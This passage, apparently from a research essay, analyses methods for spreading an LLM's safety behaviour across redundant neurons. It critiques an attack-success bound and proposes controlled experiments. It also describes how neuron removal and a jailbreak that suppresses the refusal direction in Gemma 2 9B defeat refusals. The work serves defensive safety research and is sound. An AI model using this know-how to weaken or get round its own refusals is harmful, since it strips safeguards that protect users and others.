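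The third row is harder to explain. This version practised refusing with its safety neurons switched off, so it should have resisted their removal better than the version that never did, but it was slightly worse. Switching neurons off during training was evidently not enough to create useful backups here, and the consistency loss accounted for most of the improvement. Updating the list of safety neurons during training also helped. With a fixed list, the attack success rate after neuron removal rose from 4% to 29%.

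Gao, Quan and colleagues also prove that their method lowers an upper bound on the attack success rate, but the proof doesn't capture redundancy. It assumes that an attacker succeeds by exploiting any one of s safety neurons, each with probability α, so the chance of success is

P = 1 − (1 − α)ˢ

With α = 0.1 and ten neurons, P is 65%. The proof treats neurons that were switched off in training as unavailable to the attacker, so if half of them were off, P falls to 41%. But those neurons are active again in the finished model. If training had spread safety over 20 neurons, the same formula would give 88%, because it assumes that safety fails when any one neuron fails. A redundant system fails only when enough of its parts fail together.

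Switching parts off makes training harder even when the examples are identical, and this could explain some of the benefit. Suppose an intact model gives the first word of a refusal a probability of 0.99. The loss, −log 0.99, is 0.01, so the example barely changes the weights. If switching off the safety neurons lowers the probability to 0.2, the loss is 1.61 and the same example changes the weights much more. This is why Dashtbani and Dmitrienko switch off the most important neurons first. Coalson and Hong's control does not rule out difficulty as an explanation, because refusing with ten directions missing is harder than refusing with one missing.

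A better control would use three copies of a model, trained on the same examples for the same number of steps. One would stay intact, one would train without its safety neurons, and one would train without other parts, chosen to raise the loss by the same amount. If the last two copies resisted jailbreaks equally well, harder training would be enough to explain the gain. Researchers would also need to compare the copies at the same rate of over-refusal. Coalson and Hong's advantage on harmless requests, for example, may come partly from the 200 training prompts they took from the same collection as the test.

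The researchers would have to measure how far safety had spread in all three copies, including the intact one, because Qi and colleagues' remedy shows that new examples can spread it by themselves. Safety pretraining, in which Maini and colleagues (2025) include safety-relevant data from the start, has the same problem. A model trained this way differs from an ordinary one in the amount, kind and timing of its safety data, so a lower jailbreak rate would not show which of these mattered or whether safety had become more widely distributed.

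Coalson and Hong tested the link between a dominant direction and jailbreaks more directly in one experiment. After Qi and colleagues' remedy, Gemma 2 9B still gave harmful answers to 82% of requests that used one type of jailbreak. That jailbreak weakened the signal along the model's refusal direction by 96%. When the researchers restored the signal as the model answered, the attack success rate fell to zero, whereas adding a random vector of the same length left it at 80%. The jailbreak evidently worked by suppressing this signal. A second, independent signal might have preserved the refusal, but only if the prompt had not suppressed it too.
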